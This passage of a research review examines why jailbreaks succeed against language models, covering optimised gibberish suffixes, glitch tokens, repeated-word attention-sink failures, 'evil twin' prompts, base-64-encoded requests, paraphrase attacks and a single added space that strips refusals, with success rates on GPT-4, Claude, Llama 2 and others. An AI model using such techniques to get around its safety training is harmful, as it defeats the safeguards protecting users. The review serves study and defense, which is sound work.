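The search methods use gradients to estimate how much each possible token change would raise the score of the wanted output. This only helps if the score reflects partial progress. Wu and Hilton give the counterexample of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a fixed-length code designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Inputs that produce a chosen code may well exist, but nobody can feasibly find one, because the output doesn't show whether a wrong input is close to a right one. Having many unconstrained strings is therefore not enough to make a model vulnerable. Language models are easier to search than a hash because their training depends on the same kind of gradient.

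Most prompts also don't simply work or fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assign each query $i$ a probability $p_i$ of producing a harmful output. With one reply to each of $n$ queries, the chance of at least one harmful output is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A few bad queries can account for most of the total. If 999 queries each have a probability of one in a million and one query has a probability of 1%, the total is about 1.1%, and roughly nine-tenths of it comes from the single query.

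Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The highest probability of failure in a set of queries grew predictably with the size of the set. From 900 queries, they could forecast the highest among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. They used no gradients. The queries were presumably mostly ordinary text, because a language model wrote them as requests. Rare failures evidently occur in ordinary language too, and someone who sends enough queries will find them.

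### Do strange inputs lead to cautious outputs?

One finding seems to contradict the argument directly. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report that as inputs become stranger, a network's outputs often drift towards one constant value. This value is close to the best prediction that a network could make without seeing the input at all:

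$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the correct answers in the training data and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of pictures from ten classes, $f^*$ gives each class a probability of 10%.

They tested this on eight datasets, all but one of them images, with three loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers. They measured how unfamiliar the test data was by training a separate small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The classifier's score is 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it separates the two perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to $f^*$.

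Unfamiliar inputs probably lose signal as they pass through the network. A layer's learned weights respond strongly to activations like those in training and weakly to others. The activations of unfamiliar inputs therefore shrink through the later layers until terms that do not depend on the input dominate the output. In trained networks, these terms come close to $f^*$.

The training determines whether the constant value is cautious. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for naming the class of a picture: +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, a blind guess earns $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ on average, so declining is the best choice for a network that ignores the picture. The network declined more often as they added noise to the pictures. A standard classifier, whose training never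 rewards declining, almost never declined.

The drift did not occur for adversarial inputs. Altering pictures of handwritten digits by following the gradient made the pictures stranger, but the outputs moved further from $f^*$ and the activations grew instead of shrinking. This suggests that strangeness alone is often harmless and that a deliberate search finds the exceptions. The results are averages over whole datasets, and an average can drift towards caution even if one input in a million does something else, which is all an attacker needs.

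Unfamiliar inputs can also cause errors when nobody has searched for inputs that fool the model. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the pictures moved its estimates towards the constant value, but adding scattered noisy pixels moved them away from it, and the estimated ages rose as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

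For language models, the default response to unfamiliar inputs can be almost anything. In a follow-up, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. One copy was trained to answer every question correctly, even when the original model did not know the fact. It gave more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar. Another copy was trained to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions, and it gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. A third was trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but these were assigned to questions at random, and it did not become more cautious on less familiar questions.

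These questions were unfamiliar in content but ordinary in style, so the result may not extend to gibberish. If it does, a chatbot would refuse strange prompts by default only if its training had paired strange prompts with refusals. Otherwise, it might give whatever kind of reply its training paired with the least familiar prompts.

But a drift towards a constant output cannot fully explain a successful jailbreak, because a model whose output no longer depended on its input could not give a useful answer to a particular request. The model must still process the request well enough to answer it, and fail only to refuse it.

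### Useful circuits in unusual combinations

In his forum post *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, Jacob Pfau argues that a capable model contains circuits, internal parts that do useful work, and that some inputs combine these circuits in pathological ways. He calls attacks that exploit this "cognition attacks", and his examples include optimised prompts. He uses "generalization attacks" for those that exploit gaps in what training specified. For instance, training on genuine questions may not settle what a model should do when a user claims that someone will kill them unless the model helps with something dangerous.

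In the five-step argument, models fail on strange prompts because training has not shaped the mapping for them. In Pfau's account of optimised prompts, training has shaped every part involved, and only the combination is new. The age-estimating network is arguably a small example of this, since a useful response to texture gave wrong results on noise. The two accounts are compatible, but Pfau's makes the failures less accidental. It could also help explain why such prompts transfer between models, because models trained on similar text may develop similar circuits.

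Pfau expects more training data and exploration to steadily reduce generalization attacks, but is less sure they would help against cognition attacks. He expects rewording or filtering the input to stop many cognition attacks, since it can break up the combination, but not to stop generalization attacks.

The boundary between cognition attacks and attacks that exploit gaps in training is not always clear. Pfau counts requests written in base-64, an encoding of text as letters, digits and a few symbols, as cognition attacks. These requests could equally exploit a gap in training if the safety data contained few of them.

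### What the argument predicts

The argument is useful only if some results would count against it. It makes at least five predictions:

- Random gibberish added to a harmful request should sometimes stop a model from refusing, and more often as the gibberish gets stranger by a measure chosen in advance. Ordinary text of the same length should do so less. If only optimised gibberish works, strangeness is not enough.
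- Attacks should become rarer or more expensive when the attacker must stay within ordinary text. If they remain just as cheap, strange strings give the attacker no special advantage.
- Training on a new kind of strange input should remove failures on that kind and leave many on others. If a little narrow training removed nearly all of them, the fault would probably lie in something more general, such as how the model triggers refusals.
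- Models that differ only by chance should disagree more about strange prompts than about ordinary ones. Strong transfer of gibberish between unrelated models would suggest that shared data, architecture or circuits matter more than chance.
- Prompts that succeed should produce unusual activations, and making the activations more ordinary should restore refusals. If the activations are unusual but the change has no effect, their strangeness is probably a by-product of the search.

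If random gibberish doesn't stop a model from refusing but equally strange optimised prompts do, a weaker form of the argument could still be true, namely that unfamiliar strings give an attacker an enormous space to search. A full explanation would also have to identify what the successful strings do inside the model.

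## What happens inside a model when the input is gibberish?

Some strange inputs disrupt a model even though nobody searched for them. Researchers understand two kinds fairly well, and they stem from quite different faults.

### Glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave bizarrely, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" itself. When users asked a model to repeat such a token, it might produce a different word, dodge the request or insult them. One reader asked ChatGPT what one of these tokens was, and it replied that the question lacked information. When the reader asked it to repeat the question, ChatGPT left out the token.

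Readers worked out much of the cause in the discussion under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. Several of the tokens were the usernames of people on a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. Some had posted tens of thousands of comments, so their names appeared often enough for the tokeniser to make each one a single token. The developers then apparently filtered such comments out of the model's training text, so these tokens remained in the vocabulary but almost never appeared in training.

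A token's input vector $e_v$ changes only when the token occurs in a training text $x$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_v} = 0 \quad \text{if } v \text{ does not occur in } x$$

If a token never occurs in training, its vector stays near its random starting values, and the later layers receive numbers that training has not prepared them for. GPT-2 differs slightly because it uses the same table of vectors for input and output. Training did adjust the vectors of its glitch tokens, but only to make the model less likely to predict them.

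The original report found that GPT-3 sometimes gave varying answers to glitch tokens at temperature 0, where the answer should be fixed. This oddity doesn't need the explanation above. One commenter pointed out that GPT-3 did the same with ordinary prompts, probably because of low numerical precision.

Land and Bartolo searched systematically for such tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) and found that they typically make up 0.1–1% of a vocabulary. Developers can largely prevent the problem by building the tokeniser from the model's training data. Rumbelow and Watkins noted within weeks that OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT against the original examples, although its older models still malfunctioned. A later review in the discussion describes the problem as mostly or entirely gone from newer versions.

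Glitch tokens are a very clear case of out-of-distribution failure. Anyone with the training data can measure how far out of distribution a token is by counting its occurrences, without looking at the model's behaviour. A low count can lead directly to a poorly trained vector for that token.

### One word repeated many times

A long run of one ordinary word can also disrupt a model, even though every token is well trained and the run has low perplexity. Some models told to repeat a word do so for a while and then start producing unrelated text. ChatGPT once revealed memorised training data this way.

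*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the fault to the attention sink, the tendency of transformers to give the first token far more attention than its content seems to warrant. The sink appears to help fluency, perhaps because a part of the model with nothing useful to fetch can put its attention there harmlessly.

To create the attention sink, the model has to identify the first token. In Llama 2, many parts of the first attention layer favour tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so its activations differ from those at later positions. One or two neurons in the next layer respond to this difference by adding very large values, and the layers after that attend strongly to any token with such values.

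This method of finding the first token fails on repetition. Suppose $k$ ordinary tokens come before $n$ copies of a word, and attention spreads equally over all of them. At the last copy, the output is a mixture of the vectors $v$ that attention collects:

$$\frac{k}{k+n}\,\bar v_{\text{earlier}} + \frac{n}{k+n}\,v_{\text{word}}$$

If 995 copies of a word follow 5 other tokens and all tokens get equal attention, the earlier text has only 0.5% of the weight. The rest is an average of identical vectors, which equals the vector the word would produce alone at the start. Yona and colleagues prove that the output also converges to this vector when the weights are unequal, as long as the attention scores stay bounded. The layer then marks the copies as first tokens, and later layers give them attention they should not get.

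Setting the responsible neurons to zero shrank the oversized activations of both the first token and the repeated tokens, which is good evidence that the same mechanism produces both. The researchers found similar neurons in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral. Their fix holds one neuron at its normal value for every token after the first. It stopped the drift in the examples they show. Llama 2's scores on five standard tests changed by less than one point each, but Llama 1 lost 1.83 points on a test of truthfulness. The fix does not change the underlying mathematics, and it remains unclear why the disturbance brings out memorised text. Some words cause no trouble however often they occur.

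The failures on glitch tokens and on repetition have nearly opposite causes. Training never properly set a glitch token's vector, but it did build the circuit for finding the first token, and that circuit works on almost all text. Pfau's account of useful circuits in pathological combinations therefore fits repetition well but glitch tokens badly. An optimised prompt could in principle cause either kind of failure.

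### Gibberish that imitates an ordinary prompt

Many studies of optimised prompts leave harmful requests aside and ask how gibberish can control a model at all. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took an ordinary prompt $p^*$, sampled 100 replies $d_i$ to it, and searched for another prompt $p$ that made the same replies as probable as possible. The remaining difference between the prompts is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

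$$\hat d(p^*\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\big]$$

The divergence between two prompts is zero when both make the replies equally probable. Prompts optimized to reduce this divergence often look like nonsense, and the paper calls them evil twins. One twin of a request to describe how stars form was "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect", plus a fragment of Cyrillic. Its divergence from the original was 4.4, compared with 16.3 for "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which was GPT-4's guess at the prompt from the same replies.

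A garbled string thus reproduced the original prompt's effect better than a sensible paraphrase did. This is less surprising given that the measure counts the wording of replies as well as their content, and a question and an instruction may well get differently worded replies. The search also often had the advantage of starting from GPT-4's guess. Its result then beat that guess for 92% of prompts, compared with only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

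In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, three of the same researchers used this method to look inside models. They made twins for 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, some only pretrained and others also trained as chatbots. The ordinary prompts came from four collections of instructions and encyclopedia text. They also trained a small model on children's stories, with whole words as tokens, so that its twins would at least consist of recognisable words.

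They could compare the twins with the training data for two models, Pythia-1.4B and the story model. In both, the twins used rarer tokens than the ordinary prompts did, and they used them more evenly. The measure of evenness is normalised entropy. If $p_v$ is a token's share of all the tokens in a set of prompts, and $N$ is the number of different tokens in the set, it is

$$\hat H = \frac{-\sum_v p_v \log p_v}{\log N}$$

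Four tokens with equal shares score 1, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score about 0.68. Ordinary language always scores well below 1 because a few words have such large shares. For Pythia-1.4B, the twins scored 0.93 and the ordinary prompts 0.80. For the story model, they scored 0.90 and 0.71.

The paper suggests that the search favours rare tokens because their poorly trained vectors can have stronger effects. That would make twins loosely related to glitch tokens, but a search that ignores readability would probably pick rarer tokens even without this effect.

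### Different activations, similar outputs

The researchers next trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell twins from ordinary prompts by their activations. At each layer, they took the activations at the last token, ranked the numbers by how much their averages differed between the two groups, and gave the probe only the highest-ranked ones. The probes were highly accurate even when given only a few numbers.

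The twins leave a distinctive trace, but its source is less clear. An ordinary prompt usually ends in a full stop or question mark, whereas a twin may end in an odd cluster of symbols, and a probe that uses the last position could partly be detecting this difference. Similar probes also did little better than chance at separating ordinary prompts from randomly generated ones, which should have been easy if probes simply detected unfamiliar text.

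To test whether the distinguishing activations matter, the researchers set them to zero and measured how much the ten most probable next tokens changed. Earlier work had found that changing a token or two often breaks an optimised prompt, so they expected removing these activations to affect twins more than ordinary prompts. Removing the top-ranked activations changed the predictions more than removing random ones, but contrary to their hypothesis, the effect in most layers was about the same for twins and ordinary prompts.

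The activations that best separate twins from ordinary prompts are ones that ordinary prompts also depend on, with exceptions in the first and last layers of some models. This counts against the idea that twins work through a special set of features that ordinary text doesn't activate.

They also compared the predictions for each pair of prompts after every layer, multiplying the activations by the model's final matrix as if the computation ended there. In the chatbots, the predictions for a twin and its original were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. In the models with only pretraining, the predictions tended to differ from the start but also converged late.

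The convergence in the late layers is partly guaranteed, because the search selected twins whose final outputs were similar and the researchers discarded those that remained too different. The drift in the middle layers is more informative, although those layers were not trained to produce activations for the final matrix to decode. The model seems able to compute roughly the same answer in a noticeably different way.

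### Harmful and harmless targets

In an earlier experiment, Cherepanova and Zou (2024, *Talking Nonsense*) tested whether safety training makes harmful text harder to elicit with gibberish. They searched for 20-token prompts that would each make a chatbot produce one particular sentence, using 200 target sentences from each of four sources. The table gives the share of sentences that the prompts elicited exactly.

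| Model | Wikipedia | News titles | Work emails | Harmful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

All four models are from 2023 and long out of date. The harmful sentences were the easiest to elicit from each, including the Llama 2 chatbots, whose developers had put considerable work into safety. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that safety training did not extend to out-of-distribution prompts.

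The comparison is not quite fair because the sources differ in other ways. The search worked much better with short sentences than long ones, succeeding on Llama 2-7B with 71% of sentences of up to ten tokens but fewer than 10% of those above 22 tokens. It also tended to succeed more often with sources whose text was more predictable, and the harmful sentences were fairly predictable.

The researchers also told the models in plain English to repeat each sentence. On Llama 2-7B, the harmful sentences then had an average loss of 2.5 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 8%. With successful gibberish prompts, the loss was 0.48, a probability of about 62%. For Wikipedia sentences, the probabilities were 15% with the plain instruction and 55% with gibberish. The plain instruction therefore worked less well on harmful text than on harmless text, as one would expect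 after safety training, while gibberish worked slightly better on harmful text. The gibberish figures cover only prompts that had already succeeded, which favors gibberish over the plain instruction in this comparison.

Gibberish could also recover some of what a model had supposedly forgotten. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama 2-7B to unlearn the Harry Potter books, but in 36% of cases the search found gibberish that made the model produce facts about them, compared with 66% for the original model.

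Gibberish prompts could not make the models output just any text. When the target was a random string of tokens, the search for a prompt that would produce it succeeded less than 3% of the time. The search mostly succeeded with text that the model was already likely to write. This suggests that unfamiliar prompts do not make a model's outputs essentially arbitrary, since random strings might then be about as easy to produce as sentences.

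The prompts also did not work simply by being improbable. Their perplexity was about the same as that of random token strings, but random strings typically got a reply saying that the question made no sense. In a map of activations from Llama 2-7B's last layer, successful prompts, random strings and natural prompts formed separate clusters. This comes close to testing whether improbability alone is enough, but the study did not add the random strings to a harmful request.

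The successful prompts also had some recognisable structure. Those for Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments such as "wiki", even though the target sentences never contained them. The prompts were fragile. Removing or replacing one token made more than 70% of them fail, and removing the punctuation made 97% of those for Llama 2 fail.

### The case that gibberish has usable meaning

Fragments like "wiki" suggest that the gibberish may only look meaningless to people. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examined what each token contributes. They searched for ten-token prompts that made a model continue with exactly the same words as a passage from Wikipedia, using six models of up to 12 billion parameters. Their most detailed results concern 208 prompts for Pythia-6.9B.

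They first deleted every token they could without changing the continuation. This shortened 73% of the prompts, and those lost an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. The search has to fill all ten places, so some tokens are evidently filler. The last token could almost never be deleted. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by a prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

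The researchers then tried 10,000 common tokens as substitutes at each remaining position. Some tokens were keywords, with only a few workable substitutes that were usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others were fillers, which many unrelated tokens could replace but which could not be removed. Some substitutions changed the output in a sensible way. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt, the continuation changed from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. Substitutions did not always work this predictably. Shuffling the tokens stopped nearly all the prompts from working, so the prompts depend on token order as well as keywords.

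Melamed and colleagues had reached a seemingly conflicting result. They had guessed that a twin contains a few important tokens and many that a model ignores, but replacing any one token with a fixed "unknown" symbol usually hurt twins more than ordinary prompts. Data from Rakotonirina and colleagues largely resolve the conflict. A token had about 303 harmless substitutes on average, and half of the tokens had 15 or fewer. A substitute chosen at random from the 10,000 would therefore be harmless only about 3% of the time, so testing a single substitute makes nearly every token look essential.

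Ordinary prompts behaved in much the same way. The researchers could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation. What remained often looked like a telegram or a list of loose words. The last token again mattered most, and there were keywords and fillers. Since a model can produce the same continuation from fragments of a natural prompt, it is less surprising that a search can assemble fragments that work.

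Transfer between models supports the same conclusion. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins made on Vicuna to other models and had GPT-4 grade the replies. Between 53% and 75% of the twins got the top grade on each model except Claude 3 Haiku, where 36% did. But they had started the searches for these twins from readable guesses, so words left over from those guesses could account for much of the transfer.

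In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took short passages, shuffled the words, inserted special characters, and then searched for changes that would let two small models reconstruct the original. They gave the resulting strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, along with an ordinary question about the passage. One set of passages described fictional companies and people, so the models could not answer from memory. The other came from simple arithmetic problems.

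| Version of the passage | Correct answers, invented facts | Correct answers, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with inserted characters | 54% | 27% |
| Gibberish after the search | 80% | 54% |

The middle row shows that keywords alone help a model somewhat. The search added a good deal more, and this improvement carried over to models that the search had not used. When Duan and colleagues deleted tokens from the gibberish one at a time, deleting those kept from the original passage generally changed the model's activations the most. The activations for a gibberish passage also moved closer to those for the original once the model read the question, so the question probably helped the model put the fragments in order.

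They also fine-tuned three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers in which the instructions had been turned into gibberish. In a comparison of replies, these models won 47% to 52% of the time against copies trained on the readable instructions. On a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, the largest model scored 0.748 with gibberish instructions, 0.760 with readable ones and 0.627 with random tokens, so the gibberish had clearly kept something that random tokens lack.

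These strings keep much of the original wording, which is a weak point of the experiments. In one example, the string for a sentence about a stock price rising by 20% keeps "stock", "20%", "last" and "week". When the researchers started without the original words and barred the search from using them, performance fell considerably. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that models can recover meaning from badly damaged text, but weaker evidence that strings with no readable content carry meaning.

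### Untrained territory or an unfamiliar route?

If optimised prompts work like glitch tokens, it is difficult to explain why they transfer between models. The random values left in an untrained vector differ from one model to the next, and models with different tokenisers split the same string into different tokens. Models are much more likely to share keywords and learned associations. Three other results also favour an explanation based on these: the failure to elicit random strings, the natural link between a prompt's last token and the continuation, and the ablation result that went against the hypothesis of the paper reporting it. In most of these experiments, gibberish seems to trigger computations that the model also uses for ordinary text.

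The prompts are still unusual. The model processes them differently in its middle layers, their token combinations are very rare, and a small change usually breaks the effect. Perhaps the keywords select a familiar topic while the fillers depend on accidents of one model's parameters, which would explain why only some prompts transfer to other models. "Out of distribution" would then describe the combination of tokens, which fits Pfau's account better than the five-step argument.

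The meaning-based account also leaves jailbreaks partly unexplained. Most of the prompts in this work replace an ordinary prompt entirely, so the question is how a model gets any content out of them. A typical adversarial suffix, however, follows a harmful request written in plain words. The model doesn't need to decode that request, and extracting meaning from the suffix as well should not make it less able to recognise that the request is harmful.

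## Does safety training cover fewer kinds of input than pretraining?

A model could understand a harmful request but fail to refuse it if it learned the two skills from different data. Pretraining text contains many languages, encodings, file formats and styles of writing. Safety training uses far less text, generally in English and mostly ordinary requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed this explanation in *Jailbroken* and called it mismatched generalisation. They also proposed a second explanation, conflict between a model's aims.

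On this account, a successful prompt has to be out of distribution for safety training only. If it were also unlike anything in pretraining, the model could not read it, and an attacker would get nothing useful back. The chance of a harmful answer is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{understood}) \times P(\text{not refused} \mid \text{understood})$$

As a prompt gets stranger, the model should become less likely to understand it. The model should also become less likely to refuse the prompts it does understand, if refusal depends more on familiar wording than understanding does. Suppose an unusual format cuts the share of prompts the model understands from 100% to 80%, but raises the share of those it doesn't refuse from 1% to 40%. Harmful answers then rise from 1% to 32% of prompts. If the model understands a format only 5% of the time, at most 5% of prompts can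 get harmful answers, even if it refuses nothing. The most dangerous prompts should therefore be moderately strange.

### Encoded requests

Wei and colleagues tested three chatbots from 2023: GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety testing and presented each in 30 ways, one of which left it unchanged. They labelled each reply by hand as an answer, a refusal or unclear, but did not grade the answers' quality. Several of these ways used base-64, the encoding that Pfau counts among cognition attacks.

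| Model and form of the request | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-4, request encoded | 9% | 88% | 3% |
| GPT-4, request and reply encoded | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3, plain | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3, request encoded | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Claude v1.3, request and reply encoded | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain | 3% | 97% | 0% |
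| GPT-3.5 Turbo, request and reply encoded | 3% | 6% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the encoding, so it gave almost no harmful answers. GPT-4 and Claude could read it and answered about a third of the requests. The more capable models were thus more vulnerable to this kind of prompt, as the account predicts. A simple letter-substitution cipher was harder for GPT-4, which gave unclear replies 62% of the time and answers 16% of the time. Wei and colleagues expected that later models might learn to follow instructions in this cipher too, and that safety training would have to cover each new ability.

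The middle rows fit the account less well. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered three of the 32 requests and Claude answered none. Most of the effect appeared only when the reply was encoded too. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the opening of a reply affects whether the model refuses, as Qi and colleagues also found. Perhaps the models had learned to refuse in ordinary words and were worse at starting a refusal in encoded text. If so, part of the gap in safety training concerned unfamiliar outputs, and measuring how unusual the prompt was would not reveal that part.

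For each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model. On a further 317 requests, which Wei and colleagues had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the three strongest methods worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. But several of these methods exploit conflicting aims, so the totals do not measure mismatched generalisation alone. Better evidence comes from Claude, which refused every role-play prompt, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play, but was still vulnerable to other methods.

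None of this directly shows what the safety training left out, because the companies did not publish their data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they have only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses.

### Leaving something out on purpose

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training small models on a language they created. A prompt in this language has two task tokens followed by 15 to 25 text tokens. Each task token stands for a rule that replaces every text token with another, and the correct output is the result of applying both rules. Whether a prompt is unsafe depends on the combination of task and text, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training taught the models to output a null token, which stood in for refusal, when a prompt was unsafe and to follow the instructions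 when it was safe.

The researchers left two of the language's twelve task tokens out of safety training. Each of the two stood for the same rule as one of the other ten, so the models had learned to refuse the same tasks under different names. A chatbot is in a similar position when it has learned to refuse a request in English and then receives it in another language it knows.

The researchers made six models by using three methods of safety training, each at two learning rates. All six gave the null output for at least 99.6% of ordinary unsafe prompts. But when one of the two task tokens was a held-out one, the models carried out the unsafe task with 92.3% to 100% accuracy.

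The contrast is probably a little less sharp than these figures suggest. In the same results, the models carried out the task on ordinary unsafe prompts with 5.0% to 72.8% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect null output. By that measure, held-out tokens made a very large difference after two of the training methods and a smaller one after supervised fine-tuning, where accuracy without them was already 51.6% or 72.8%. Even so, held-out tokens raised accuracy in all six models, and the researchers knew in advance which tokens safety training had left out.

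They also looked at activations. Safety training had separated the activations of safe and unsafe prompts into two clusters. If $\mu_S$ and $\mu_U$ are the centres of these clusters and $a(x)$ is the activation for a prompt, the measure is

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x)-\mu_U \rVert - \lVert a(x)-\mu_S \rVert$$

A prompt at distance 8 from the unsafe centre and 3 from the safe one scores 5, and a negative score means the prompt is closer to the unsafe centre. Successful attacks, including those with held-out tokens, had activations much like those of safe prompts. Safety training's changes to the models' parameters had a strong effect on ordinary unsafe prompts but little effect on these attacks.

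So a prompt can be out of distribution for safety training without producing unusual activations. These models refused prompts they classified as unsafe and answered all others as usual. In the five-step argument, the output for an unfamiliar input is largely accidental, but here it was a correct answer that training had shaped well.

The models had only about three million parameters, and their language had a dozen tasks. A large chatbot may represent equivalent words in similar ways, so that learning to refuse one also teaches it to refuse the other. However, Jain and colleagues give an example from a real model, Llama 2 70B, which refused a request in English but answered it in Kannada, a language of southern India.

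Evidence from less-used languages is harder to interpret, however, because a model may fail to refuse a request that it simply hasn't understood. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into a language with little training text avoided nearly all refusals but seldom produced a useful answer. Safety training may well have failed to cover that language, but the models also had little ability to use it.

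### Small changes to ordinary requests

Encoding a request or translating it into another language changes it a lot. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, studied prompts much closer to the original requests. They picture the safety training data as a small region, usually inside the pretraining data, which is inside the set of all meaningful text. They ask how far refusals extend beyond the safety training data.

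For each of 100 harmful questions from a public benchmark, they used language models to write about 1,000 paraphrases and about 1,000 other questions on the same subject. They didn't ask for jailbreaks or select variants by whether they worked. The related questions were about as probable under a language model as the originals, so they would not stand out by perplexity. The table gives results for five of the models they tested.

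| Model | Original questions answered | At least one paraphrase worked | At least one related question worked | Average share of paraphrases that worked | Average share of related questions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 67% | 89% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 53% | 91% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 68% | 89% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 92% | 99% | 26.4% | 12.3% |
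| Mistral 7B | 35% | 91% | 97% | 35.7% | 9.5% |

Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the first three models were trained on the benchmark's questions, because the models refused all of the originals. If so, the models learned to refuse those questions but did not reliably refuse close variants, which supports the idea that safety training has limited coverage.

The same models look better in the last two columns. GPT-4o refused almost 98% of the paraphrases or otherwise handled them safely. Its safety training evidently extended well beyond the exact wording of the originals, although even a small failure rate matters with a thousand attempts per question. The failures were also concentrated on some of the questions. If every paraphrase had an independent 2.2% chance of working, nearly every question would have had at least one success, but a third had none.

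The automatic judge adds some uncertainty. If it wrongly marked 1% of safe replies as harmful, a thousand safe replies would produce about ten false successes. That error rate seems too high for plain refusals, since only 3% of the original questions produced any successes when GPT-4o answered each one 100 times. But the judge may make more mistakes on replies to variants, which are less likely to be plain refusals.

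It is also unclear whether distance from the original question explains the successes. On GPT-3.5, the share of questions with at least one success fell as the researchers required variants to be closer in meaning to the original, but stricter requirements also left fewer variants that could succeed. The related questions also contained details that the originals lacked, which could have made an answer more likely regardless of distance.

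### A single extra character

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that occurs without rewording the request. A chatbot's software puts the user's message into a fixed template, which ends with a marker showing that the model's reply comes next. The researchers discovered the failure when an error in another experiment added a space after that marker. On 100 harmful requests, adding the space raised the share of replies without a refusal from 3% to 100% for Vicuna-7B and from 21% to 58% for Mistral-7B. The share stayed at 0% for Llama 2.

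Lin and colleagues classified replies by whether they contained refusal phrases. This method tends to overstate success, although it agreed with their check of 80 outputs in 74 cases. Ordinary users of a chat website can't normally edit the end of the template. Lin and colleagues present the change as a way to study how models behave, not as a practical attack.

Their explanation begins with the tokeniser. Spaces are common in English, but tokenisers usually merge them with the words that follow, so a space seldom appears as a token by itself. When the researchers tokenised 10,000 web texts, a number followed a lone space at least 96% of the time for most of the tokenisers, which suggests that the same pattern is usual in pretraining. A model that starts its reply with "1" has probably started a list, and a list is unlikely to contain a refusal.

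The models' replies partly support this. None of them began with a number without the extra space, but 82% of Vicuna's and 97% of Mistral's did with it. However, the first Llama model's non-refusals also rose from 1% to 92%, even though the type of its first token did not change, so the explanation may not fit every model.

To find out why Llama 2 was unaffected, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 instructions. The copy trained on the unchanged examples still failed on 99% of harmful requests with the extra space. The copy trained with a space in front of each example failed on 23%, but it remained vulnerable to punctuation marks. This matches one prediction of the argument from unfamiliar inputs, that training on one kind of strange input should fix that kind and leave others.

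Lin and colleagues note that many of the characters that worked are very common in training data, so the results do not support rarity as the only explanation. These tokens differ from glitch tokens, whose vectors training has barely changed. The model learned in pretraining what usually follows these common tokens, but its later training has not taught it to refuse in that position.

### Does the model become less certain?

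Jeong, Bae and colleagues (2025) name out-of-distribution inputs as the cause of jailbreaks and look for signs of this in the model's uncertainty. In *Playing the Fool*, they propose that altering a harmful request in ways that safety training did not cover makes the model less sure that the request is harmful, and so less likely to refuse. They tested text requests on GPT-4 and requests that combined text with images on several other models.

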